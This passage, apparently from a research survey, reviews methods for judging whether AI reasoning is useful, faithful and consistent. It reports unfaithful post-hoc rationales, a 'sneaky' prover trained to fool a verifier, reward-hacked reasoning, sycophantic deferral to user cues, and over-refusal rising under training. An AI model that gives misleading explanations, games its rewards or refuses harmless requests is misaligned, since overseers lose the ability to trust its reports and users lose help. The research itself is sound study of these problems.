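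### What this means for CREST

CREST's follow-up questions are multiple choice, so MMLU-Pro is the closest match of the three benchmarks. The evaluator must answer without reasoning first, so it relies on the rationale and its own knowledge. A high follow-up score could therefore come from a sound argument, a clearly stated answer or the evaluator's knowledge, and CREST doesn't measure these separately.

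The evaluator's own knowledge affects the two training stages unequally. The follow-up pairs compare rationales for the same question, so the evaluator's knowledge of that question should largely cancel out, leaving the quality of the argument and how plainly the text names the answer. The filter applies one threshold to every question, so rationales will pass more easily where the evaluator knows the subject.

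Letting the evaluator reason before answering would reward partial arguments that it can't use when it answers immediately. But it would also take more compute, and the evaluator would have more opportunity to solve the problem itself, in which case the rationale would get credit for the evaluator's work.

### Measuring leakage

Well before the current reasoning models, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer, correct or not. They trained another model as the observer and tested it with the question and explanation together, the question alone, and the explanation alone.

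Comparing the first two tests shows how much the explanation adds:

effect = 1(right with question and explanation) − 1(right with question alone)

The third test detects leakage. If the observer can predict the answer from the explanation without seeing the question, the explanation counts as leaking. The leakage-adjusted score is

LAS = ½ · (average effect for leaking explanations + average effect for the others)

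Suppose 85 of 100 explanations leak and improve the observer's accuracy by 5 points on average, while the other 15 improve it by 20 points. A plain average gives 7.25 points, but LAS gives 12.5 because it weights the two groups equally.

Hase and colleagues applied this to CommonsenseQA, one of the question sets later used for CREST. With explanations written by people, the observer predicted the answer 90.1% of the time and the LAS was 14.7. With explanations from a model trained to justify its own answers, the observer did slightly better, at 92.3%, but the LAS was −1.3. The model's explanations would have looked as good as the human ones if judged by the observer's accuracy alone.

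Hase and colleagues stress that good explanations often leak the answer, and by the observer's test, about 85% of the human explanations for CommonsenseQA did. A convincing argument points to its conclusion even without stating it, so the test can't cleanly separate stating an answer from arguing for it. People may not separate them either, since crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations rose with leakage and had little relation to LAS.

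More recent work uses similar checks. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a verifier model tries to predict the answer from the question and the reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measure transfer utility, the average accuracy of weak models that continue a rationale cut off at various points. To check for leakage, they recalculated this score using only the portions before the correct answer first appeared. The ranking of the models that wrote the rationales stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean an identical order).

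### How much of a rationale a weaker model needs

A weaker model can sometimes benefit from a small part of a stronger model's reasoning. Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the opening of rationales by Qwen3-32B, a much larger model in the same family, and had it finish them. On AIME 2025, the first 20% markedly raised its accuracy, including on problems it had previously failed. Rationales by GPT-OSS-20B, which comes from a different developer and writes quite differently, also helped, though less. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that an early part of a rationale can give another model an approach to complete.

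Bachmann and colleagues also used partial rationales to detect correct answers reached by luck. They cut a rationale at successive points, had the model that wrote it finish it 128 times from each, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. This success rate should climb as the important steps of a sound solution appear, but in a lucky one it stays near zero until the answer itself arrives. The rate jumped late in this way in 20% of the correct AIME 2024 solutions by Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14% of those by Qwen2.5-7B and none of those by Qwen3-32B. In one example, the model wrote that its earlier reasoning did not support the answer. Generating 128 continuations at every cut would probably take too much compute for a training reward. RLTR's single random cut takes far less, but gives a much rougher signal.

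The success rates also show that models and people find different steps difficult. In one AIME problem, a woman walks nine kilometres and stops at a coffee shop. A small Qwen2.5 model set up and solved two equations for her speed, which most people would consider the hard part, yet its success rate barely rose. The rate jumped only when the model put the speed back into an equation to find the length of the stop. A reward based on transfer to small models would encourage writers to spell out the steps that small models find hard, which may not be the steps human readers need explained.

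Stronger models don't necessarily write more useful rationales. Roytburg and colleagues compared 12 open models on mathematics, science and law school admission questions, using only problems that all of them had solved. Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.2 1B continued the rationales. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th for transfer utility. One likely reason is that a capable model can skip steps that a weaker model needs.

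The pattern has large exceptions. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy, at 70%, and ranked first and third for transfer utility. Overall, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, and controlling for rationale length barely changed it. A model can therefore be both accurate and useful to a weaker reader, but these are different skills.

### When the evaluator reads bad reasoning

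A good score for rationales must also be low when the reasoning is bad. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) tested this by having four models write rationales and then rewrite them with a fatal error, keeping the same length and tone. Seven other models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, answered the questions when given each version. The table gives averages over all 28 pairs of writer and evaluator.

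| Questions | Evaluator reached the writer's answer | Evaluator's own errors that the rationale corrected | Evaluator's right answers lost to corrupted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.6% | 73.2% | 49.2% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 96.0% | 73.4% | 40.4% |
| ARC | 81.9% | 64.0% | 27.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5% | 74.0% | 29.9% |

The first two columns probably include a lot of copying, because the writers had instructions to end with their final answer and Aggarwal and colleagues don't describe removing it before the evaluators read the text. For the corrupted versions, the writers had instructions to leave the answer out, so the last column depends more on the reasoning.

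When one model acts on another's reasoning, the last column measures harm, so lower is better. When the goal is to score rationales, higher is better, because bad reasoning gets the low score it should when it leads the evaluator to a wrong answer. If the evaluator ignores the error and answers from its own knowledge, the bad reasoning gets full credit. On ARC and CommonsenseQA, both of which CREST also uses, evaluators kept about 70% of their right answers after reading corrupted reasoning.

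That figure exaggerates the problem, because one of the writers, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, often returned correct reasoning when told to corrupt it. Phi-4-Reasoning was the most effective writer at this task, and evaluators given its corrupted rationales lost 54% of their right answers on ARC and 55% on CommonsenseQA. Even so, a reward for correct answers would have rewarded nearly half of those rationales.

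These percentages cover only questions that the evaluator could already answer, where its own knowledge is most likely to hide an error. Human and machine annotators also checked a sample of the corrupted rationales. Among the rationales on which they agreed, they judged about a quarter to be incoherent. The evaluator may therefore have answered some questions wrongly because it was confused, rather than because a false argument persuaded it.

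Larger evaluators are not always more resistant. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, kept more of its right answers on all four benchmarks than any other evaluator, including Llama 3.1 70B. Individual evaluators can also have unusual weaknesses. Mistral 7B reached the writer's answer 97% of the time on GSM8K but only 33% of the time on CommonsenseQA, where every other evaluator reached it at least 77% of the time. Used alone, Mistral would give low scores to many rationales that every other model could follow.

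### Reasoning that people can check

An older line of work trains models to write solutions that a weaker model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

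Their alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover then trains in two roles. The "helpful" role is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. The next round trains a new verifier on solutions that include the latest sneaky ones, so it regularly sees convincing errors. The verifier only judges solutions, whereas the evaluator in RLTR finishes them.

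Over successive rounds, the contractors got better at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small verifier was used in training. By the end, they found these solutions as easy to judge as the original model's, and the solutions were considerably more accurate. A pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge had design flaws, suggested that the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch. These results are better evidence about readability than the transfer studies because they come from testing people directly, but they cover only school mathematics under a strict time limit.

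The verifier's size mattered here too. Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. If so, having a model evaluate its own rationales, as CREST does, may be a poor choice for long training, though CREST gives no model an adversarial role and scores the rationales only once.

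Training for readability made the model less accurate. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the accuracy of the model trained in the original game at 60%, compared with 80% for the one trained only on answers. They avoided this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check while keeping the same answer. In their experiments with Llama 2 7B, the solver scored 57.0% on school mathematics and the translated solutions 56.9%, while the model trained in their version of the original game scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Even if people do, they would be checking an argument written after the solver had settled on its answer, and that argument may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

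## Whether the model itself used the rationale

A rationale that helps a second model may have played no part in the first model's answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reflects what determined the answer. An unfaithful explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, and it can even be correct, valid and useful.

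The square-root problem from the previous section shows that an argument can have some of these properties without the others. An identity reduces the problem to 28² + 3 · 28 + 1, which gives the answer, 869. In the table, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its steps, whether or not the steps are true.

| How the model got its answer | What it wrote | Correct answer? | Valid argument? | Useful to a reader? | Faithful? |
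|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the identity | The identity and the calculation, ending in 869 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remembered 869 | The same text | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Used the identity, but took 28² to be 774 | That calculation, ending in 859 | No | Yes, from a false step | Partly | Yes |
| Remembered 869 | "I remember that the answer is 869" | Yes | No | Only by stating the answer | Yes |
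| Remembered 869 | Some true remarks about the product, then 869 | Yes | No | Only by stating the answer | No |

The rationale that ends in 859 is wrong but faithful, because it contains the error that caused the wrong answer. Someone debugging the model would learn more from it than from a correct derivation by a model that had memorized 869.

A follow-up score can't distinguish a model that derived 869 from one that remembered it and then wrote out the same derivation, because the same evaluator gives the same text the same score. Having the model evaluate its own text, as CREST does, doesn't help either, since the model can already produce the answer.

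*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) deliberately created this case by training a model on ordinary rationales, paired with prompts that gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. A comparison model was trained on the same rationales, but its prompts did not give the answer. Only the prompts differed, so the rationales in both training sets were equally good as arguments.

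### When the answer comes before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) checked whether the answers of five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, were already settled before the models wrote a rationale. The models answered two-option questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether a social action was acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Just before each model began its rationale, the researchers recorded its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and tested whether a linear formula could predict the eventual answer from them.

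The formula was usually accurate, as measured by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The formula's AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task outside logical deduction. On logical deduction, where writing a rationale raised the accuracy of four of the five models, the formula's AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88.

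An answer can be predictable even if the model hasn't settled on it before reasoning, since features of the question may indicate which answer honest reasoning will reach. A more direct test replaced the rationale with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the model changed its answer at most 20% of the time. The test used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so it provides less evidence about the model's mistakes.

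Replacing the rationale with a misleading one had a larger effect. Every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism questions, the task where rationales helped least. A model can reach an answer without a rationale and still change it after reading a misleading one. Therefore, in any test that holds a rationale fixed, an evaluator following the rationale is not evidence that the model that wrote it relied on it.

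Cox and colleagues also pushed the models' activations towards the opposite answer as the models wrote their rationales. This changed the final answer more often than a push of the same size in a random direction. Sometimes the model then made up a fact to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In other cases it stated only true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Because the push continued throughout the rationale, the experiment shows that this internal signal influences the answer, but not that the answer was fixed at the start.

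### Cutting the rationale short

No one can directly observe everything that determined an answer, so tests of faithfulness rely on indirect evidence. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes a weaker and a stronger test. The weaker test checks whether the reasoning and the answer are both what they should be. The stronger one changes the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes with it.

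Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, built a measure of the stronger kind, called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). They cut the rationale off after each token and make the model answer at once. If the full rationale has T tokens, then

CIR = (1/T) · [ JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T) ]

Here pₖ is the probability that the model gives its original answer after only the first k tokens of the rationale, and p_T is that probability after the whole rationale. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. It runs from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms.

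Suppose a model gives its answer with probability 0.95 wherever the rationale is cut. Every term is 0, so CIR is 0. If the probability is instead 0.1 for the first 80% of the rationale and 0.95 after that, each early term is about 0.62 and CIR is about 0.5.

The average depends on where the important step comes. If the same jump happened after the first 10% and the model spent the rest of the rationale checking its work, CIR would be only about 0.06, although the answer depended just as much on the reasoning. A low CIR is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the model had settled its answer in advance.

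Their second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the rationale is clear enough to stand alone. A program deletes the answer from the rationale *t*, leaving *t′*. A verifier model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows the reasoning to an answer twice, once with the question *q* in view and once without it:

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), otherwise 0

where ŷ is the verifier's answer. Neither measure uses the correct answer. A rationale can score well on both while leading clearly, and causally, to a wrong one.

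### What outcome training did to both measures

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that programs can generate and check. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The two measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

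This is probably because the model could learn many of these puzzles without reasoning in words. The researchers trained a second copy to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copy that wrote rationales was about 5 points less accurate on average than the one that didn't. On the remaining tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This comparison supports the view that the low-scoring rationales contributed little to the answers, and it doesn't depend on how CIR averages over the text. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number-placement puzzle eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from its instructions.

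On difficult competition mathematics, CIR improved from 0.23 to 0.51 with training, SR from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. But a model can depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning is wrong. The rationale that the researchers print from the trained model is a flawed positive, a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square of area 4.5. The model described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area.

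### Rewarding causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues then added each measure to the outcome reward in separate training runs:

reward = outcome reward + α · SR

reward = outcome reward + β · CIR

Calculating CIR for the reward involved cutting the rationale at only ten points, to save computation. A weight of 1 worked best for both rewards. Each reward raised its own measure and generally raised the other too, while final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome training alone. The rationales contained more intermediate steps and explicit calculations, but their wording became less varied. Neither reward reliably helped on tasks the model almost never solved to begin with.

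A model can raise its SR reward by repeating the question in its rationale, because the verifier then has the same information both times and will tend to give the same answer. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, SR−, which also removes any restatement of the question from the rationale before the verifier reads it. Scores on this test rose too, so repetition can't explain the whole improvement.

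Some of the extra steps were false. One rationale from the CIR-trained model gives the decimal value of hexadecimal 2 as 8. Another, from the SR-trained model, includes the conclusion that a puzzle has no solution because two approaches need the same number of swaps. The rewards made the reasoning more specific, which makes mistakes like these easier to find, but they didn't penalize the mistakes.

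A little supervised training before reinforcement learning also raised both measures. The researchers chose eight tasks with very low scores on both and first trained the model on rationales written by a stronger model, o3-mini. With 64 of these examples, CIR ended near 0.4 and SR near 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and under 0.1 without them. Accuracy was also higher. This is probably the simpler fix when good examples are available, but the added rewards don't require examples.

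### Predicting the model instead of the right answer

Counterfactual simulatability is another way to test a rationale. It measures how well someone who has read the rationale can predict the model's answer to a changed input. Like CREST, it uses follow-up questions, but it compares the reader's predictions with the model's own answers, even when those are wrong.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations contribute to these predictions. An observer, here another language model, sees the original question, the model's answer and a slightly different question. It predicts the model's answer to the new question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

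normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the normalized gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, most drawn from real records. In one task, the model had to decide whether a patient had heart disease, and the second question changed up to two details about the patient. Explanations helped observers predict the answers of every model, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 was asked about a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, which contradicts that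 principle.

Some failed predictions may be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models can answer and explain differently each time they run, so a single run can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues used one answer per question, so part of the misleading share may come from models that were simply inconsistent.

The choice of follow-up question matters too. Mayne and colleagues cite an earlier example in which a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. This explanation isn't enough to predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because it doesn't include the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

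### A model with a stable misconception

Predicting a model's answers differs most clearly from answering correctly when the model is consistently wrong. Suppose a model consistently attributes the seasons to the Earth's distance from the Sun. When asked why July is warm in Europe, it answers that the Earth is closest to the Sun then. The table shows four follow-up questions.

| Follow-up question | The model's answer, which its rationale implies | Correct answer |
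|---|---|---|
| Is July a summer month in Australia? | Yes | No |
| Is the Earth closest to the Sun in January? | No | Yes |
| Would Europe have seasons if the Earth's orbit were a perfect circle? | No | Yes |
| Would Europe have much the same seasons if the Earth's axis were not tilted? | Yes | No |

An observer who reads the rationale can predict all four of the model's answers, so the rationale gets full marks for simulatability. It scores 0 out of 4 for follow-up correctness because an evaluator that follows it gets every question wrong.

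Suppose the model recites the textbook explanation about the tilt of the Earth's axis but still answers new questions as if distance were the cause. An evaluator that follows the rationale will answer 4 out of 4 questions correctly, while an observer that uses it to predict the model's answers will get 0 out of 4.

The textbook explanation is more useful to a student, but an engineer deciding whether to trust the model needs to know about the misconception. Training on follow-up correctness alone could hide the misconception if the model learned to write better explanations without changing how it answers new questions.

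### What simulatability can miss

Being able to predict a model's answers from its rationale doesn't show that the model used the rationale. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth compared rationales that models wrote before answering with explanations that they wrote afterwards. Two language models then tried to predict the answers to related yes/no questions. The weaker one improved by 30 percentage points with the rationales and 32 with the later explanations, and the stronger one improved by 15 and 16. The later explanations were just as useful for prediction, even though they can't have caused the answers they explained.

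Their later comparison, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), gave a different result. On questions about short passages, rationales improved exact predictions by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer improved them by only 3 to 4. The follow-up was another question about the same passage, so a longer rationale might help by discussing more of the passage.

Hong and Roth tested whether a model used its own rationales by checking how well those rationales predicted a different model's answers. Llama 3 8B's rationales improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. So about three-quarters of the benefit required no information specific to Llama. The rest may reflect how Llama in particular answers.

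Mayne and colleagues found a similar advantage for self-explanations. A model's own explanations predicted its behavior better than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models have some self-knowledge that outsiders lack.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

If simulatability can measure explanations, it can also train them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a rationale when it enables an observer to predict the model's answer to a changed input. In the main version, the change is the removal of a cue, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The method has five steps:

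1. The researchers add a cue to a two-option question.
2. The model answers with the cue, writing a rationale, and answers again without the cue.
3. An observer reads the cued question, the rationale and the answer, then predicts what the model said without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its rationale to be more open about the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts.
5. Training makes the rationales that led to correct predictions more likely and the others less likely.

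A rationale scores 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′ and 0 otherwise, where x is the cued question, r the rationale, y the answer, x′ the question without the cue, y′ the model's answer to x′, and g the observer's prediction. The formula doesn't include the correct answer to the question.

In one example, the model had to judge whether a woman had acted wrongly by eating her husband's last donut. The user said they thought the answer was no. Before training, the model answered no and presented this as its own moral judgement. After training, it first argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate and said it would normally answer yes. It then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no. Training had made the model more open about deferring to the user, but it still deferred.

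Hase and Potts report a gain of 35 points on questions with inserted cues. The measure combines how often the observer detects a cue's influence (recall) with how often it raises a false alarm:

G-mean = √( recall · (1 − false alarm rate) )

An observer can't get a high score by always blaming the cue or never blaming it. On a set of logical inference questions, training raised recall from 12% to 87% while the false alarm rate stayed below 3%. At a 3% false alarm rate, that recall gives a G-mean of about 92%. Across four sets of questions, gains ranged from 31 to 48 points. An observer that saw only the answers didn't improve, so the gains came from the rationales. The effect also carried over to new cues and new question sets. The models' accuracy usually changed by at most a point or two.

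The gain was only about 2 points on generic follow-up questions, which were variations written by a language model, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely one. On two of the four question sets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better rationales. On the other two, the rationale's contribution to the observer's accuracy rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. The method therefore works well when the hidden influence is a single planted line, but there is little evidence yet that it makes rationales more faithful in general.

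The method also did poorly with cues that argue against an option, such as a fake code comment marking an answer as incorrect. Training Qwen3-235B raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues that favored an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against one. Those cues changed the model's answer nearly as often (18% of the time, compared with 22%), so a lack of influence doesn't explain the difference. Hase and Potts suggest that the cause may be language models' known difficulty with negation.

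### Explanations that mislead stronger readers

Planted cues are convenient because researchers know what to look for. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues instead looked for unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations and ran experiments to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused it.

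The method also found unfaithful rationales that no one had planted. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and gave the show's popularity as the reason. The model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses after the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to imitate reports of these experiments when explaining their own behavior. Five observers of varying strength predicted whether a change to the prompt would change the behavior, with and without the explanation. The untrained models' explanations didn't help, while those from the trained models made the weakest observers more accurate and the strongest ones less accurate.

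The trained explanations named specific causes and described supporting experiments, but they were often wrong. Trusting them could do little harm to a weak observer, whose predictions were already poor. A strong observer could already predict fairly well from the conversation alone, so a confident false explanation made its predictions worse. A training reward based on a weak observer could therefore favor explanations that mislead a stronger one.

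This doesn't directly contradict the results for Counterfactual Simulation Training, because Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to imitate reports and didn't reward successful predictions. Their questions were also much more varied than the cue tests. But it is a reason not to judge explanations with only one observer, especially a weak one.

Training the models to answer a narrower question worked better. When the researchers asked them only whether a particular change would alter their behavior, the trained models predicted new cases about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same conversation. However, a different model trained on the same data predicted the behavior equally well, so the trained models may have learned only facts about their behavior that an outsider could also learn.

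*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that a model's self-explanations can match its current behavior even when its training data describes its old behavior. The researchers trained models to explain how cues affected their answers, using fixed descriptions of how each model had behaved before training. Training changed the models' behavior slightly, so some descriptions became out of date. In those cases, the models' explanations matched their new behavior 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. This happened only when the researchers also trained the model to keep its behavior close to the original.

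### Training behavior and self-description to match

When a model's description of itself doesn't match its behavior, training can change either one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, do both. Their method asks a model for a general description of how it behaves, separately asks it to respond to a specific request, and rewards it when the two agree. The loss is

L = λ · L(behavior) + (1 − λ) · L(explanation)

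With λ = 0, training changes only the descriptions. With λ = 1, it changes only the behavior, and values in between change both.

The first experiment used simulated coins, each with a name and its own probability of landing heads. A model had learned to produce realistic sequences of flips for each coin, but it was poor at stating the probabilities. Training the model's descriptions to fit its own flips raised the fit between the stated probabilities and the flips (R², where 1 is perfect) from 0.24 to 0.64 on coins left out of this training. A model trained directly on the true probabilities of the other coins reached 0.62.

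In the second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B described its rules for refusing different categories of request, such as those that encourage discrimination. Another model read each rule and wrote one request that Llama should refuse and one that it should answer. Before training, Llama refused only 36% of the requests that its rules implied it should refuse. After training on the descriptions alone, it refused 92%, mostly because the rules had become more accurate.

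Training the behavior to match the rules cut the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful content from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. The rules did not become more useful for predicting what the model would do on borderline requests. With λ = 0.5, safety and prediction both improved. Harmful attempts succeeded 3.5% of the time, and the normalized gain in prediction was 66%.

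Models rewarded only for agreement often gave "be safe" as their rule for every situation, a rule compatible with almost any response. To counter this, Pres and colleagues asked for specific conditions and had several judges with conflicting ethical views decide whether a response followed the rule. Judges are more likely to disagree about a vague rule, which lowers its score. The researchers also penalized refusals that the rule didn't call for, since a model that claims to refuse everything and does so is perfectly consistent.

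Even a precise match between a model's stated rule and its response doesn't show that the model uses the rule. The model writes each without seeing the other, so they can agree even if the rule has no influence on the response. Agreement also doesn't make a rule sensible. A model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb", and accurately describes this policy, would be easy to predict but would refuse to help a history student asking about bombs in the Second World War.

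## Why consistent answers can still be false

A model can agree with itself about matters of fact and be wrong every time. Many methods nevertheless treat agreement as a sign of correctness. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. True statements never contradict each other.
2. If two of a model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them is therefore wrong.
3. Bad reasoning tends to scatter its answers, so it gives different ones when the question changes slightly.
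4. Answers that stay the same are therefore probably right.

The first two steps are simple logic, but they only show that inconsistent answers contain an error. Consistent answers might contain errors too. The conclusion depends on the claim that bad reasoning leads to inconsistent answers (the scattering premise). This is a claim about how models behave, so it needs evidence.

### What a contradiction proves

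Contradictions are most useful where nobody knows the right answer. If a forecaster gives a football team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, however the team does. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) must hold

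Here x₁, x₂ and so on are questions, f gives the model's answers, P is a relation between the questions, and Q is a relation that the true answers must have when P holds. In the football example, P is that a team can't win without surviving the group stage, and Q is that the chance of surviving is at least as high as the chance of winning.

One consistency test used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Even a beginner can see that the two ratings can't both be right, but can't tell which is wrong.

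Language models in 2023 contradicted themselves far more often when forecasting. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events and counted a contradiction as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then told the model to work out the opposite of each question before answering both together.

| What should hold | Strong contradictions | With the instruction |
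|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases of a question get the same probability | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| The probabilities of two related events obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction removed most of the contradictions between opposites, but it didn't help with the other two checks. Failures on those rose by about five cases each, which is only weak evidence of harm. A model can therefore become more consistent on one test without becoming more consistent in general.

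In another experiment, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant suspects bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it denied bail but changed its decision when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. It was inconsistent much less often than in forecasting. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model could follow a simple rule because each case had only a few features. They note that such a rule may be consistent without being legally correct. For example, a model that denied bail to everyone would always pass this check.

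A contradiction is harder to interpret when an evaluator answers follow-up questions about a fixed rationale. It proves that one of the evaluator's answers is wrong, but the rationale may be fine. For example, when Phi-2 accepted an option and then apparently accepted all the others too, it may have misread the rationale.

### Whether bad reasoning scatters its answers

Self-Consistency Sampling relies directly on the premise that flawed reasoning gives scattered answers, but Wang and colleagues checked only that sound reasoning gives stable ones. They don't report repeating the check with flawed solutions, which would have tested the premise.

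They do calculate how many different answers flawed reasoning should produce. If a question has N options and the model finishes the rationale M times, the expected number is

1 − (1 − p)^M + (N − 1) · [1 − (1 − (1 − p)/(N − 1))^M]

where p is the chance of picking the correct option. With four options, four attempts and p = 0.25, this gives about 2.7 different answers, well above the single answer expected from sound reasoning. But the formula assumes that the model spreads its wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. If the flawed reasoning always leads to the same wrong option, the number is 1, and the rationale looks perfect.

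A rationale based on a common misconception can lead to answers that are consistent but false. Suppose a question asks which of two iron balls lands first when someone drops them from the same height, ignoring air resistance. The balls land together, but a rationale argues that gravity pulls harder on the heavier ball, so it lands first. Shuffling the options, paraphrasing the question or doubling both weights won't change that answer. An evaluator that follows the rationale will also reject every other option, including the correct one.

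A better follow-up question can sometimes expose the error. Galileo asked what would happen if someone tied a heavy ball to a light one. If heavier objects fall faster, the lighter ball should hold the heavier one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy ball alone. But the pair weighs more, so it should also fall faster. The misconception therefore leads to two contradictory answers. Writing a question that reveals such a contradiction takes more thought than rewording the original question.

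Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often language models repeat the same wrong answer. They asked Qwen and Llama models trivia and science questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model got wrong. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a greater share of the larger models' mistakes.

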